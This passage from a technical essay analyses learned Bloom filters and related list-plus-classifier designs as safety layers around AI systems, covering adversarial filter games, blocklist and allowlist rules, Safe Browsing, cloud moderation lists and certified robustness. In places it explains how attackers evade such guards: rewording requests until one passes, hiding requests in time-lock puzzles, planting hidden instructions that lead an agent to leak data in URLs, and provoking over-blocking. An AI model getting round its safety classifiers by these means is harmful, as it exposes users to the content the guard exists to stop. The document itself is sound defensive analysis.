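bits, where λ is the length of each key. For the phishing list at the 1% target, this comes to 1.31 + 1.29 = 2.60 MB, plus 32 bytes for two 128-bit keys. That is more than the 2.04 MB of a conventional filter, which needs only one key to be resilient. A builder can divide the memory more efficiently, but the comparison with a keyed conventional filter remains the important one.

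Almashaqbeh and colleagues made this comparison with a numerical model that assumed a list of 1.7 million addresses and a memory budget of 2 MB. The classifier used 1 MB and the two filters used 0.5 MB each. The attacker controlled a share of the queries and split them equally between high and low classifier scores. In this model, PRP-LBF had a lower false positive rate than a keyed conventional filter as long as fewer than half of the queries were hostile.

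The stated sizes do not seem to support a crossover at one half. A conventional 2 MB filter has 9.4 bits per address and a false positive rate of about 1.1%. The two smaller filters average only 4.7 bits per address, because the classifier takes half the memory. No matter how the addresses are divided between them, the standard formula gives false positive rates a and b that add up to at least 20%. If a quarter of all queries are hostile and go to filter A, and another quarter are hostile and go to filter B, these queries alone produce an overall false positive rate of at least 5%, compared with 1.1% for the conventional filter. The figure of one half needs independent confirmation.

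When every query is hostile, PRP-LBF cannot have a lower false positive rate than a keyed conventional filter with the same total memory. PRP-LBF's filters A and B together hold the same members as the conventional filter in at most the same number of bits. At least one of them therefore has no more bits per member than the conventional filter, so its false positive rate is at least as high. An attacker who can tell which filter is weaker will send every query there. PRP-LBF can do better only on honest queries, most of which go to the filter with the lower rate.

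In the phishing classifier example, a builder with 2.04 MB in total could give filter A, which holds the 765,000 recognised addresses, a false positive rate of 10%. The remaining memory would give filter B a rate of about 0.17%. Only 0.5% of honest queries for harmless addresses would reach filter A, so the overall rate for honest queries would be about 0.22%, compared with 1% for a conventional filter. Hostile queries sent to filter A would succeed 10% of the time, so PRP-LBF would have a lower overall rate than the conventional filter only while hostile queries made up less than about 8% of the total. A builder who expects more attacks can move memory from B to A, which lowers the attacker's success rate but raises the false positive rate for honest queries.

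Almashaqbeh and colleagues also tested working code, without an attacker, on about 223,000 malicious and 428,000 harmless addresses. The keyed learned filters usually had fewer false positives than keyed conventional ones of the same size, but the difference disappeared with much larger memory budgets.

### An attacker who may decline to bet

In Naor and Yogev's game, the attacker must name an item at the end. Naor and Oved later proposed a harder test, bet-or-pass, in which the attacker may decline. A correct bet earns 1/ε, a wrong one loses 1/(1 − ε), and passing earns nothing. With ε at 1%, a correct bet earns 100 and a wrong one loses about 1.01, so random guessing breaks even on average. A filter satisfies the test if no realistic attacker can expect more than a negligible profit.

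Letting the attacker pass catches failures that an average can hide. A builder might produce a broken filter that answers yes to everything once in every 200 builds, and otherwise produce one with a false positive rate of 0.5%. An attacker who must always bet wins about 1% of the time, which meets a 1% target. But if the attacker may pass, they can make a few queries first, bet only if the filter seems broken, and make a profit.

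Tirmazi proves that a standard Bloom filter protected by a keyed pseudorandom function fails the bet-or-pass test in all practical cases. The result is plausible because the number of 1s in the array varies a little from one build to the next. An attacker can estimate from the answers whether the array is fuller than average and bet only when it is. The attacker's profit may be small, but the definition allows only a negligible profit. The two filters in PRP-LBF are also keyed standard Bloom filters. Almashaqbeh and colleagues do not claim that the design passes this test.

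For bet-or-pass, Almashaqbeh and colleagues propose Cuckoo-LBF, which replaces each of the two Bloom filters with a cuckoo filter. A cuckoo filter has two tables and gives each item one possible cell in each. It stores a short fingerprint of the item, computed with a secret key, in one of those cells. To answer a query, the filter computes the item's fingerprints and compares them with the contents of both cells. A keyed cuckoo filter of this kind passes the bet-or-pass test. The classifier sends every query to one of two such filters, so the whole structure passes too. Almashaqbeh and colleagues leave open whether Cuckoo-LBF is also secure in the game they use for PRP-LBF, although one of their theorems states that bet-or-pass security implies security in that game.

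Cuckoo filters can miss members, which matters more for a safety layer than a slightly higher false positive rate. If both of an item's cells are full, the software moves an existing fingerprint to its alternative cell, which may displace another fingerprint, and so on. This process can fail when the tables are too full. The test code for Cuckoo-LBF stops after 5,000 moves and skips the item, which the filter then misses unless the item happens to match another fingerprint. Almashaqbeh and colleagues warn that a cuckoo filter finds every member only if its parameters are well chosen, and they cite experiments that found missed members in leading implementations. A builder who needs to guarantee that the filter finds every member must rebuild it with larger tables or new hash functions after any failed insertion.

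### Security against false positives is not security against misses

In all of these games, the attacker wins only by finding a false positive. The definitions assume that the filter finds every member and that the attacker cannot change the classifier or the stored bits after the build. Proving that a learned filter is "secure" in this sense therefore adds no guarantee against missed members. Missed members are the more important error for a blocklist, since the owner of a listed phishing page wants the filter to report that the page is not on the list.

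PRP-LBF depends more heavily on a frozen classifier than a plain learned filter does. Like the partitioned filter, it looks for a member in the wrong place if the score crosses a boundary in either direction. All 1.7 million phishing addresses would depend on the classifier repeating its decision, compared with 765,000 in the plain design. Cuckoo-LBF has the same problem because it also uses the score to choose a filter.

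If the score depended on where a page is hosted, the owner of a listed page could move it from server to server until its score crossed the threshold. The keys would not prevent this, because they hide where items are stored and don't affect the score.

The builder could remove the dependence on the classifier by inserting every member into both filters. But a single keyed Bloom filter would protect equally well against missed members, with half as many entries and no classifier.

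## Using the design as a safety layer

To use a learned Bloom filter as a safety layer, a designer has to decide what counts as an item, what goes on the list and what happens after a yes. An item could be a user's request to a language model, a file, a web address that an AI agent is about to open, or a tool call (a command that a model issues to another program). The list might hold prompts that have already bypassed the model's safeguards, hashes of known malware, or phishing addresses. A yes can trigger a milder response than refusal. *Real Time Mode*, part of Google's Safe Browsing documentation, suggests showing a warning, moving a message to the spam folder or asking the user to confirm.

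Nobody appears to have proposed this design as a safety layer around an AI model, so the rules and drawbacks below are inferences from the properties of the data structure, except where a named source supports them. The closest published work uses learned Bloom filters to detect malicious web addresses. *DeepBF* (2021) combines one with deep learning for this purpose, and Dai and Shrivastava tested Ada-BF on similar data.

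### Blocklists and allowlists

The construction rules out missed members. Whether that protects anyone depends on what the list is for.

| | Blocklist (yes means refuse) | Allowlist (yes means let through) |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Refuses something harmless | Lets something unvetted through |
| Missed member | Lets a known harm through | Refuses something approved |
| What the guarantee prevents | A known harm getting through | An inconvenience |

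The design guarantees no false negatives, so a blocklist built this way never lets a listed item through, which is the dangerous error. On an allowlist, the same guarantee only prevents the inconvenient error of rejecting a listed item. The filter can still accept an unlisted item, which is the dangerous error in this case, and how often that happens depends on the classifier.

If an AI agent may run any command on an approved list without asking, a learned Bloom filter storing that list would let every approved command run, along with any other command its classifier scored highly enough. A command that deletes a temporary folder can differ by a few characters from one that deletes a user's documents, and Reviriego and colleagues showed with their attack that a learned filter readily accepts slightly altered versions of items it already accepts. An allowlist therefore needs an exact table,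 or a keyed conventional filter with a very low false positive rate.

### Two rules for adding a classifier

A designer may still want to use a classifier alongside the list, because the classifier can flag harmful items that nobody has listed. The designer then needs to combine the two answers so that the classifier's mistakes don't undo the list's protection.

For a blocklist, the layer must refuse every listed item, whatever the classifier outputs. This determines the outcome in the first two rows of the table below, and the classifier can decide the other two. For an allowlist, the layer must refuse every unlisted item, which determines the last two rows and leaves the first two to the classifier.

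| List check | Classifier | With a blocklist | With an allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | Flagged as harmful | Refuse | Refuse |
| Listed | Not flagged | Refuse | Allow |
| Not listed | Flagged as harmful | Refuse | Refuse |
| Not listed | Not flagged | Allow | Refuse |

The two columns give two rules:

- With a blocklist, block an item if it is listed OR flagged.
- With an allowlist, allow an item only if it is listed AND not flagged.

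Under both rules, the classifier can only turn approvals into refusals, so even an attacker who controls it cannot release an item that the list check would have stopped. If the allowlist is a keyed Bloom filter with false positive rate p, a new unlisted item gets through with probability at most p plus a negligible amount, and if the allowlist is an exact table, the item never gets through.

Swapping "and" and "or" in these rules removes the protection. An operator tired of false alarms might block an item only if it is on the blocklist and flagged, but a known harm could then get through if the classifier missed it. Allowing an item if it is on the allowlist or not flagged is just as bad, because unlisted harms pass whenever the classifier misses them, and a trusted site that attackers have since taken over passes even if the classifier flags it.

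The safe rules cause more false refusals. With a blocklist, the false refusals of the classifier and the list check add up, as false positives do in a learned Bloom filter. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of a model that returns a probability for a judgment the developer specifies, notes that an external guard can reduce exposure to harmful requests but adds false refusals and computation. It also notes that good classification alone does not show how a guard changes the complete system. One reason is that the language model behind the guard may already refuse many of the same requests. If it does, the guard prevents less harm than one would expect from its detection rate, while its false refusals still add to the model's own.

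### Storing the whole list

A safety layer should store the whole blocklist in the conventional filter, so that the list check recognises every member without the classifier. A plain learned Bloom filter resembles the OR rule, since it returns yes if either the classifier or the backup filter does, but its backup filter leaves out 765,000 of the phishing addresses, which depend on the classifier alone.

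A safety layer must also block any item that gets a positive result from the filter storing the whole list. In the sandwiched design, the initial filter stores the whole list, but a positive result only sends the item on to the classifier, so the design can still miss a member whose score later drops below τ.

In the phishing example, storing all 1.7 million addresses with a false positive rate of 0.5% takes 2.34 MB of memory, or 2.37 MB including the classifier.

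| Design | Size | Overall false positive rate | Listed addresses that depend on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned Bloom filter | 1.31 MB | 1% | 765,000 |
| Whole list at 0.5%, with classifier | 2.37 MB | 1% | None |
| Whole list at 1%, with classifier | 2.07 MB | 1.5% | None |
| Whole list at 1%, no classifier | 2.04 MB | 1% | None |
| Whole list at 5.2%, no classifier | 1.31 MB | 5.2% | None |

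At the 1% target, the whole-list version takes 1.06 MB (81%) more than the learned filter. At the 0.1% target, it takes 3.39 MB instead of 2.59 MB (31% more). The gap narrows because the classifier misses more members at the stricter target, so the learned filter has to store more of the list.

With the extra megabyte, the operator no longer has to freeze the classifier. The operator can retrain it, replace it, raise its threshold or give it registration records that change from day to day, and the layer will still block every listed address, even if the classifier is hostile. Classifier updates are also smaller, because a new classifier of the same size adds only 0.026 MB to a download, while the learned filter also needs a new backup filter, for a total of about 1.31 MB.

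The whole-list version no longer saves memory, which was the original purpose of a learned Bloom filter. It is larger than a conventional filter with the same false positive rate, and the classifier is useful only for flagging harmful addresses that are not on the list. Memorising members doesn't help, since the filter stores them all anyway, so the builder has to test the classifier on harmful addresses that it was not trained on. The phishing network recognised 45% of the addresses on its own list, but that is weak evidence of how many new phishing pages it would catch.

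The smaller version is still useful when memory is limited and the classifier doesn't change. Google (2024) reported that its list of harmful sites was growing rapidly and that some devices lacked the resources to maintain it. If a device could spare only 1.31 MB, a conventional filter beside the classifier, with a false positive rate of 0.5%, would have room for about 935,000 of the 1.7 million addresses. The learned filter stores the same number and also covers the other 765,000, as long as the classifier keeps giving each address the same score. An operator can reasonably expect consistent scores if it ships the classifier and filter as one unit and scores only the address itself.

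The alternative is to fit the whole list into 1.31 MB and accept a false positive rate of 5.2%. This is better if a false positive only triggers a second check, such as a query to a server that holds the exact list. The learned filter makes more sense if the device is often offline and every false positive would block a harmless page.

### Safe Browsing

Google Safe Browsing, which warns users of Chrome and other software about dangerous sites, pairs fixed lists with learned detectors. Chrome's standard protection used to check addresses against a list stored on the device and updated every 30 to 60 minutes. Google found that most unsafe sites existed for less than ten minutes, so many could come and go between updates. In 2024, Chrome began to check addresses against a list on Google's servers, which can include a site as soon as Google discovers it. Google's *Overview* of the current protocol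 describes this as a move from allowing by default to checking by default.

In real-time mode, the browser stores a list of likely benign sites and several lists of threats. If an address is on the benign list, the browser still compares it with the local threat lists, which is quicker than querying the server. Otherwise, the browser sends the first four bytes of the address's hash to the server, which returns the full hashes of any known threats that begin with those bytes. This is a milder form of the AND rule, because the browser runs a further check on an address that is missing from the benign list instead of refusing it automatically.

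The lists also differ in how they store items. According to Google's *Local Database*, the benign list holds full 32-byte hashes, while the threat lists hold only four-byte prefixes. Like a Bloom filter, a list of prefixes matches every member but sometimes matches other items too. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, so with 1.7 million prefixes, about one unlisted hash in 2,500 would match by accident. Such a match leads to one request to the server, which compares the full hash. A false match on the benign list would be more serious because the address would skip the server's up-to-date list, but 32-byte hashes make such a match practically impossible. Whether or not Google intended it, this arrangement uses more memory per item where a false positive is more dangerous.

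The guarantee for listed sites depends on the network. If the real-time request fails, the browser falls back on its local threat lists. Under the procedure in Google's *Local List Mode*, it then requests confirmation of any match from the server, and if that request also fails, the result is "safe". A listed site can pass during an outage, or when an attacker blocks the connection, unless the browser has recently stored a confirmation. A stricter browser could treat an unconfirmed match as dangerous. With 1.7 million prefixes, it would wrongly flag only one unlisted hash in 2,500 during the outage. Even when everything works, the browser guarantees only a warning. Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private* says users can always choose to visit the site anyway.

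The learned detectors extend this protection, but without a guarantee. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes how Chrome runs Gemini Nano, a language model on the user's device, when a page does something typical of these scams, such as taking control of the keyboard. The model extracts signals such as the page's apparent purpose, and Safe Browsing combines them with other data to reach a verdict. Bawa and colleagues call language models "relatively effective" at classifying websites but give no error rates. Chrome sends these signals only for users who have chosen Enhanced protection. Other users benefit later, when Google adds the newly found sites to its blocklists.

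Malware detection has a similar division. Antivirus programs have long compared files with signatures (hashes or byte patterns from known malware), and many now add learned detectors for files that match no signature. Chrome warns users about downloads on Google's list of unsafe files, subject to the same network limits. Users with Enhanced protection can also send suspicious files for further scans that look for new malware. For an unlisted file, the user depends on the detection rate of these scans. Google does not give that rate or say how much of the scanning relies on machine learning.

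### Lists around language models

Cloud companies offer exact-match lists alongside the classifiers that moderate language models. Azure AI Content Safety scores text for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, and customers can add blocklists of their own terms. The service reports list matches and classifier scores separately. In Microsoft's sample response, the word "bleed" matches a blocklist while the score for hate is 0. The customer's software therefore has to apply the OR rule, and if it uses only the scores, a listed term can get through. Customers can also choose to end the analysis at the first list match, so that the classifier doesn't affect the result for matching text.

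Amazon's Bedrock, a service for running language models, has a comparable word filter. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, it can block exact matches in both prompts and responses. Filtering responses comes close to a safety floor, though a very narrow one. The filter stops any response that contains a listed phrase, if the customer has set it to block matches and not just report them.

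Bedrock's learned filters sort content into four levels of confidence that it is harmful, from none to high, and the customer chooses which levels to block. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* states only that a stronger setting makes the service more likely to filter harmful content, and no setting guarantees that it will.

Neither service needs a learned Bloom filter for its lists. Both limit customers to 10,000 custom items, and even the small phishing network would save memory only on lists of at least about 59,000. Azure also limits each term to 128 characters, so a full list stored as plain text takes at most about 1.3 MB at one byte per character.

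An exact table also avoids false matches, which matters here because each prompt contains many phrases to look up. Bedrock's filter accepts phrases of up to three words, and a 500-word prompt contains 1,497 of them. A Bloom filter with a false positive rate of 1% per phrase would wrongly match at least one phrase in almost every such prompt, which would make the service unusable. To keep false refusals to 1% of these prompts, the rate would have to be about one in 150,000 per phrase. That would take only 25 bits per item, or 31 kB for the whole list.

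Guaranteeing that a filter catches every listed term also doesn't guarantee that it catches all harmful text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms to find documents relevant to biological risks in a language model's training data. Another language model extracted the terms from 15,231 scientific papers and then checked that each term was relevant on its own. An exact search finds every occurrence of a listed term, but the researchers could only measure what share of the relevant documents the list would catch. It caught about 98% in each of two evaluations, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant in one evaluation and 44% in the other.

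Chrome's AI agent, which carries out tasks on websites for a user, combines fixed lists with learned checks. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the agent must get the user's confirmation before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records. Chrome identifies these sites with a fixed list, so the agent is guaranteed to ask before opening any site on the list. A separate classifier scans pages for hidden instructions aimed at the agent, but Parker acknowledges that it "cannot flag everything".

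The agent also follows the AND rule for addresses that its model generates. An attacker could trick the model into writing a user's private data into a web address, which would send the data to whoever runs the site. A fixed check therefore restricts these addresses to known public ones. If the site is new to the task, a second model must also judge it relevant. A learned Bloom filter would be a poor way to store the known addresses, because a public address with someone's data added to the end closely resembles a stored one, and the classifier might accept it.

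### Over-blocking as an attack

The OR rule puts no limit on how much the classifier can refuse, so an attacker can disrupt a service by provoking false positives. The blog tianpan.co (2026) describes security research in which inputs of about 30 characters caused safety classifiers to block at least 97% of later legitimate requests. This account is second-hand, and the figure needs checking against the original research. An attacker could cause such an effect, for example, by planting the input in a shared template or conversation history that the classifier reprocesses with every new request.

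If the backup filter stores the whole list, the operator can switch off the classifier during an attack and still block every listed item. A filter that stored only the items the classifier misses would then leave 765,000 phishing addresses unprotected. The operator can also refuse list matches but only ask for confirmation when the classifier alone flags an item. An attacker who provokes false positives in the classifier then causes delays instead of refusals, although users who get too many confirmation requests may start approving them without reading.

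Someone who can edit an exact-match blocklist could block almost every English prompt by adding the word "the", without having to fool the classifier. On Azure, a new term usually takes effect within five minutes. In Microsoft's examples, an application uses the same key to analyse text and to add terms, so anyone who stole that key could make such a change. An operator can reduce the risk by giving the application a credential that cannot edit lists, requiring a second person to approve changes, and testing each new entry on a sample of ordinary traffic before it takes effect.

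Deletions from a blocklist let known harms through, while additions can disrupt a service. On an allowlist, additions let harms through. The operator should therefore restrict deletions from a blocklist and additions to an allowlist most tightly. To investigate complaints, the operator also needs the full list, with a record of who added each entry and why.

Automatic additions to a blocklist need the same care. If a learned detector adds a harmless site, the list check will block that site for every user until someone removes the entry, even if the detector is retrained. Google's standard protection covers only sites that Safe Browsing has confirmed to be unsafe, which suggests that sites are checked again between detection and listing.

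## Harmful inputs that are not on the list

Let H be the set of all harmful inputs and K the listed part of it. The layer is guaranteed to refuse every member of K, but not the rest of H. An unlisted harmful input gets through if the classifier scores it below τ and the conventional filter does not match it by accident. If that filter's false positive rate is ε, an unlisted input that scores below τ gets through with probability 1 − ε, or 99.5% in the phishing example.

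An altered version of a listed item is no longer on the list. The classifier may still catch it, as it usually did in the tests by Reviriego and colleagues, but in the phishing experiment the classifier missed 55% of the listed addresses. Altered versions of those addresses probably score below τ too, and the backup filter, which matched the originals, will almost certainly not match them. If so, the system catches more than half of the listed addresses only in their exact form.

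### Why a 95% detection rate does not carry over

Suppose a service receives a million harmful requests (all the numbers here are invented). Of these, 30% are exact repeats of listed requests, and the layer blocks all 300,000. The classifier catches 95% of the other 700,000 and misses 35,000. With ε at 0.5%, accidental matches stop about 175 of the missed requests. In total, the layer blocks about 96.5% of the harmful requests.

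Both percentages depend on how the senders behave. The 30% holds only if people resend known text unchanged. The 95% is an average over the tested wordings, and an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version passes. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, after 20 attempts and 95% after 59. An attacker who learns from the refusals may need fewer. A frozen classifier gives the successful wording the same low score every time. If all million requests used that wording, the layer would block none of them until someone added it to the list.

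*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that bypassed 12 published defences for language models. The attacks were adapted to each defence, and most had success rates above 90%. The original papers on most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

A better classifier would miss fewer harmful inputs, but there is a theoretical limit to what a fast one can catch. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) construct language models that no efficient prompt filter can protect. Their main proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. A prompt that looks ordinary can hide a harmful request inside such a puzzle. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster than the model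 cannot detect it. A list would not help, because every prompt can contain a new puzzle.

Ball and colleagues' result rules out a general proof that a small, fast filter can protect every language model. They acknowledge that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways, so the result does not show that filters fail on the models people use.

A designer can extend the guarantee beyond exact members of the list by covering a neighbourhood of each member, certifying the classifier's verdict within a radius, or bounding the share of harmful inputs that the classifier misses.

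### Covering a neighbourhood of each member

The simplest extension converts every input to a standard form, for example by changing it to lower case, removing extra spaces and decoding encoded text. The builder stores the standard form of each member, and the layer converts each query the same way before checking it. The guarantee then covers every input whose standard form matches a member's. This takes no extra memory, but it can give a harmless input the same standard form as a harmful one, and it covers only the alterations the designer foresaw.

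*Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports that a classifier caught all 100 encoded harmful prompts after a preprocessing step decoded them. At the same threshold of 0.25, it caught none of 60 prompts from an attack that restructures the request, and most of those scored about 0.02. An exact list placed after the same decoding step would also have missed the restructured prompts, unless it already contained them in that form.

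Resizing an image or saving it in another format gives it a new hash, although it may look exactly the same, according to the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children (ICMEC). An exact list therefore misses the altered copy. A perceptual hash is designed to give similar images similar hashes. PhotoDNA, which companies use to find known images of child sexual abuse, converts an image to greyscale, divides it into a grid and assigns a number to each square, according to Microsoft. With perceptual hashes, the neighbourhood of a listed image is all images whose hashes are close enough to its own.

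Storing a list of perceptual hashes takes far more memory than a Bloom filter. A PhotoDNA hash has 1,152 bits (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*), so the hashes of 1.7 million images would take 245 MB, 120 times as much as a Bloom filter with a false positive rate of 1%. Putting the perceptual hashes into a Bloom filter would not work, because its hash functions would map similar hashes to unrelated positions.

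A wider neighbourhood also includes more unrelated images. ICMEC puts PhotoDNA's chance of a false positive at 1 in 10 billion. If that is the rate for one pair of images, an upload checked against 1.7 million listed images has about a 1 in 5,900 chance of a false match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found near-matches after hashing about 25,000 to 131,000 images, depending on the matching threshold. They also report high rates of both false matches and misses.

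Perceptual matching guarantees something only about the distance between hashes, which may not reflect how similar two images look to a person. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) found that PhotoDNA handles lossy compression well but cropping less well. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) concludes that PhotoDNA is unreliable when someone deliberately alters an image, whether to avoid a match or to cause a false one. Perceptual matching also covers only copies of images that someone has already identified, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a new photograph, even an unaltered one.

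### Distance-sensitive Bloom filters

*Distance Sensitive Bloom Filters Without False Negatives* (Goswami, Pagh and colleagues, 2016) examines how little memory a filter needs if it must never miss anything close to a member. It treats each item as a string of d bits and measures distance by the number of positions in which two strings differ (the Hamming distance). For a radius r and a factor c greater than 1, the filter behaves as follows.

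- If the query is within distance r of a member, it always answers yes.
- If the query is farther than c·r from every member, it answers no, except with probability ε.
- For distances in between, it may give either answer.

When c is small, the builder randomly assigns each of the d positions to one of m groups. An item's signature has one bit per group, which records whether the item has an odd or even number of 1s in that group. Changing one bit of the item changes exactly one bit of its signature, so two items that differ in at most r positions have signatures that differ in at most r bits. The filter stores every member's signature and returns yes if any of them differs from the query's signature in at most r bits.

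This filter never misses an item within distance r, regardless of the random assignment. False positives occur when changes in the same group cancel out and make a distant item's signature look close. Using more groups makes this rarer.

The published bounds on how much space the filter needs depend on which false positives it is allowed to give. These bounds hold up to constant factors and under some conditions on the size of the list.

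| False positives permitted | Minimum number of bits | Bits the filter uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | n · d, as much as storing the list | not applicable |
| Rate ε for each distant item | n · (r/c + log(1/ε)) | n · (r/c + log(n/ε)), for c of 2 or more |
| Rate ε on average over all distant items | n · (r²/d + log(1/ε)) | n · log(1/ε), for r up to √d |

In the last row, covering a neighbourhood takes no more memory than an ordinary Bloom filter, up to a constant. But that row uses an average over random bit strings, and real queries do not resemble random bit strings, so a safety layer needs the stricter bound for each item. A narrow zone between "near" and "far" also takes more memory. For c between 1 and 2, the minimum memory can grow in proportion to 1/(c − 1).

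The large constants in the published formula make the signatures long. With c = 2, each signature's length is 96 times the larger of r and 2 · log2(n/ε). For 1.7 million members and an ε of 1%, that is about 5,250 bits for any r up to 54, more than four times the length of a PhotoDNA hash. Goswami and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are large but report that signatures saved significant space in preliminary experiments. Their filter also reads every signature for each query. Looking up every neighbour of the query in an ordinary Bloom filter would be no better, since a 1,152-bit string has about 255 million neighbours within distance 3.

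Faster designs use locality-sensitive hashing, which makes nearby items likely, but not certain, to share a hash value. These designs can therefore miss items close to a member. *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler, 2024) proves that, under mild assumptions, an attacker who adapts to earlier answers can find a query that makes such a search fail, and can find it exponentially faster than by random sampling. The design without false negatives has no such query within distance r of a member.

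A more basic difficulty is that an input's Hamming distance from a listed item does not show whether the input is harmful. In the usual text encoding, the digit 1 and the letter l differ in five bits, so if a list holds "examp1e.com", an imitation of "example.com", a filter with r = 5 is guaranteed to block the genuine site as well. Inserting one character at the start of a text shifts all the later characters, which can move the text far outside any useful radius without changing its meaning.

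### Certifying the classifier within a radius

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee around any input that the classifier flags, whether or not it is on a list. The software makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. Suppose that a noisy copy gets a yes with probability p, where p is more than 1/2. If an attacker shifts the input by a distance s, the two clouds of noisy copies still overlap, and the probability of a yes cannot fall below

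Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above 1/2 as long as s is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

No change shorter than R can reverse the vote, whatever method the attacker uses to find the change. When σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, R is 0.58.

The software has to estimate p from samples, so the certificate holds only with high confidence and takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) cites earlier work that used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image and more than 1,500 hours of GPU time for 50,000 images, or almost two minutes per image. Random noise can also change a borderline verdict from one run to the next, so a designer who adds smoothing to a learned Bloom filter should store the whole list in the conventional filter.

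Recent methods certify more inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, published in 2026, reports results for one such method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The size of a change to an image is the sum of the changes to all its pixel values. The method certified correct answers for 86.1% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at a radius of 3. The best earlier method in the comparison certified 69.8% and 29.2%.

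*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to perceptual hashes. Its system, DualShield, adds noise to both the listed image and the upload, compares their hashes many times and takes the majority answer. It also makes a small change to each image before publication so that later copies are harder to disguise. Across eight hash functions, the average success rate of attackers with full knowledge of the system fell from 98.6% to 11.8%.

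That result depends on changing the image before anyone else has it, which an operator cannot do with abusive material that offenders have already circulated. The result for smoothing alone, which reduced the success rate to 43.8%, is more relevant to such material.

DualShield's average certified radius was about 0.3. For a 224 × 224 RGB image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly across the image alters each value by about a fifth of one of the usual 256 brightness levels. The hashes often withstood much larger changes in tests, but without a guarantee. The certificate does not cover cropping or rotation, and for one hash function the defence raised the share of cropped or rotated copies that escaped matching from 0.5% to 23.6%.

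Text has no natural equivalent of faint noise, so some methods delete random parts of the input instead. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses this approach to certify classifiers against a limited number of edits. In the simplest version, the software deletes each word with a fixed probability, say 90%, classifies what remains, and takes a majority vote over many such trials. Suppose a trial on the original text gives a yes with probability p. If an attacker inserts k words, a trial deletes all of them with probability 0.9^k, so the chance of a yes is still at least 0.9^k · p. The vote stays yes as long as this exceeds 1/2. Even when the original vote is unanimous, this guarantees the result against at most six inserted words, and an attacker can add far more. *AdaptDel* varies the deletion rate with the input to get better certificates.

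*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) presents a detector of toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) that uses a network whose internal state cannot amplify small changes. The method certified 58.8% of toxic examples at a radius of 0.0001, but only 5.9% at 0.002.

The advertised guarantees of some defences that smooth a language model's answers depend on stronger assumptions. SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the model complies. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds in practice and instead assumes that the attack fails with high probability.

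Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, repair each altered copy of a prompt before the model reads it. Their theorem guarantees that a vote over N copies results in a refusal with 99% probability if the model refuses a single copy with probability at least 1/2 + √(ln 100 / 2N). This threshold is 98% for ten copies and 65% for a hundred. The vote makes a fairly reliable refusal more reliable, but the theorem doesn't ensure that the model will refuse a new attack often enough to meet the threshold.

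Certification also cannot correct the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier misses a harmful input, smoothing may certify the wrong label. A builder could certify a neighbourhood around each listed item that the smoothed classifier flags, but the listed items it misses would still be caught only in their exact form.

### Bounding the share of misses

Conformal calibration protects no particular input. Instead, it limits the share of harmful inputs that score below τ. The operator collects n harmful examples that played no part in training and scores them with the finished classifier. For a permitted miss rate δ, the operator sets τ to the k-th lowest score, where

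k = ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋.

With 999 examples and a permitted rate of 1%, k is 10, so τ is the tenth-lowest score.

The proof assumes that the next harmful input is exchangeable with the 999 examples, meaning that every order of the thousand inputs is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. The new input's score is then equally likely to take any of the thousand places in the ranking. It falls below τ only if it takes one of the ten lowest, which has a probability of at most 10/1,000, or 1%.

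Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) use this rule in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* to decide whether a robot's planned action is safe. They note that the bound holds even for a poorly trained classifier. For a miss rate of δ, the operator needs at least 1/δ − 1 examples, which is 99 for 1% but 999,999 for one in a million.

The 1% miss rate is an average over all the sets of examples the operator might have collected. With 999 examples and continuous scores, about 46% of such sets give a threshold whose true miss rate is above 1%, and about 7% give one above 1.5%. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) found a similar problem in a system that checks surgical videos, which exceeded at least one of its limits in 19% to 32% of resampled calibrations. An operator who wants more certainty can use the fifth-lowest score as the threshold, which keeps the true miss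 rate at or below 1% for about 97% of sets.

Conformal risk control extends the rule from counting misses to weighting them by severity. It bounds the expected value of any loss between 0 and 1 that falls as the system becomes more cautious, as described in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). An operator could therefore count a missed request for a weapon more heavily than a missed insult.

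With conformal calibration on harmful examples, the operator no longer controls the false positive rate, because τ may fall far below the value that a learned Bloom filter would use. To miss only 1% of phishing addresses instead of 55%, the phishing network would have to flag many more harmless pages. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applies the method to false positives instead and keeps language-model classifiers within a 1% target, but this leaves the miss rate unbounded. A single threshold can meet both targets only if the classifier separates the two groups well enough.

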